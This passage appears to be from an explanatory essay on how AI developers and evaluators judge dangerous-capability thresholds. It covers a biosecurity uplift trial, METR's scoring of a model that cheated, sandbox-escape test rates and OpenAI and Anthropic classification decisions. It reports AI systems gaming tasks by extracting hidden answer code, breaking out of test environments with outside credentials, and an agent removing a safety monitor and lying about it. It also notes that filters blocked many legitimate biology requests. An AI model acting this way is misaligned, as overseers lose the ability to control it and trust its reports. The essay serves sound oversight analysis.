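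In their trial, Hong and colleagues chose participants by published rules, registered the main outcome in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI. In these respects the trial is far better evidence than any incident file. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial can rule out very little. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut novices' chances by about three-quarters, multiplied them by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between. By a rough calculation, that range runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. A developer that requires stronger safeguards when a model adds three points, as in the previous section's example, could not tell from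 this trial whether it needed them.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still suggests that a very large effect was unlikely for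 these people and these models.

The trial's implications for later models or more skilled users are much less clear. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined group with some training might get far more out of the same model. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026, so a regulator that waited for a trial of this quality would always be judging old ones.

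### How scoring changes a result

Automated tests are quicker, but their results can depend on the scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

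METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs is the most obviously biased option, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the result. Whether to count those runs as failures or successes depends on the threshold. Cheating is a failure if the threshold concerns whether a model can do weeks of honest software work, but if it concerns whether a model can get around security barriers, some of the cheating demonstrates that ability. The Insurance Institute's researchers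 faced a similar choice over which Waymo crashes to count, which also changed their result severalfold.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores from OpenAI. This approach is reasonable when a test fails, but the conclusion then depends on the model being about as capable as the trend predicts for its date, and the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

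The check was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review covered confidential information and did not change any conclusion, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When fewer incidents are not reassuring

A lower incident count does not necessarily mean that a model is safer. METR regarded GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as mildly good news about OpenAI's monitoring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

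In tests reported in November 2026, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Most could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance, and better training may explain most of it, but the test alone cannot show how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

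In a similar example, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with tempting shortcuts available. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcuts in 56% of tests and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. The incident doesn't contradict the test, which covered a different situation, but it shows that a clean result can be poor evidence of how a model will behave in situations the testers did not include.

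### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided

OpenAI classified Astra in two stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert opinions, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

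On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and this time it described its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

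The August announcement resembles a provisional limit. OpenAI acted under stated uncertainty, collected more evidence and made a firmer decision 25 days later, a much quicker review than NHTSA's of the air bag test speed. The September decision is closer to the view that the threshold should come from tests. Incidents played little direct part in either, since Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI changed its safeguards because of the attack.

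OpenAI seems to have read its own definition cautiously. Part of its definition of the Critical level refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems are not many. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had further evidence, because the company designed the second test, ran it and chose which results to publish.

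In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not have settled whether the model had crossed it, because the trial studied novices using older models.

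The reasoning behind this decision is closer to the view that a rule must wait for adequate evidence. Anthropic acknowledged a serious ability and still declined to apply the higher classification, whereas OpenAI applied stricter controls before it was sure. The companies' controls differed less in practice than their classifications did, because Anthropic already blocked most biology research on Fable, the version for general use. Anthropic also changed the threshold. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A judgement that a model is below a threshold means less if the developer can redefine the threshold two months later.

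The company's own controls also had a gap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic's August report downgraded its February verdict. A count of blocked requests would have shown nothing unusual in those exchanges, because the filters were not on to block any.

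### Whether to classify a model before the evidence is clear

The argument for early classification is that evidence of danger can be understated or late. Tests tend to understate what a model can do, and most break-ins in Anthropic's review had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. A developer that waits for clear proof may not get it until an attack happens. AISI admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its tests and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The rule for weighing two errors implies that a developer should act even at a low probability of danger when missing a danger would be far worse than taking a needless precaution.

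Early action is also fairly easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If the second cut came on top of the first, Anthropic removed about 91% of the original blocks within a few months.

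Those cuts are also the best evidence of the drawbacks of precaution. If Anthropic could drop 85% of its blocks without letting through dangerous work, most of them had been stopping legitimate researchers. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt ordinary tasks, including work to defend computer systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Developers can measure these drawbacks within weeks, which makes them easier to weigh than the harm that precautions are meant to prevent.

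A stronger objection to "cannot rule out" is that no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a developer that applied the phrase strictly would have to put every new model in the top category. OpenAI has partly moved in this direction. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, it said that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In October 2026 it placed a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model costs $1 per million input tokens and that OpenAI suggests using it to process invoices. OpenAI released it to all paying ChatGPT users on several plans, with the protections it had built for Astra.

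If those protections work, cheap access to a Critical model may be safe. But OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. Once most new models are in that category, the label will no longer distinguish a model that barely qualifies from one that is far more dangerous. A developer could avoid this by publishing the scores behind each classification, or by adding a higher level before it needs one.

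On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, which would give a finer scale. The Vanguard USA reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit in that range would be based on a pattern in a handful of models from one company. It would also have to come before the abilities it is meant to prevent, so nobody could check the prediction without crossing the limit.

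At the end of November, Anthropic went further than classification and delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. This provisional limit uses no incident data. It has the fixed review date that the air bag rule lacked, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, and competitors, regulators and the public would need to know what standard it has to meet to tell whether the delay had achieved anything.
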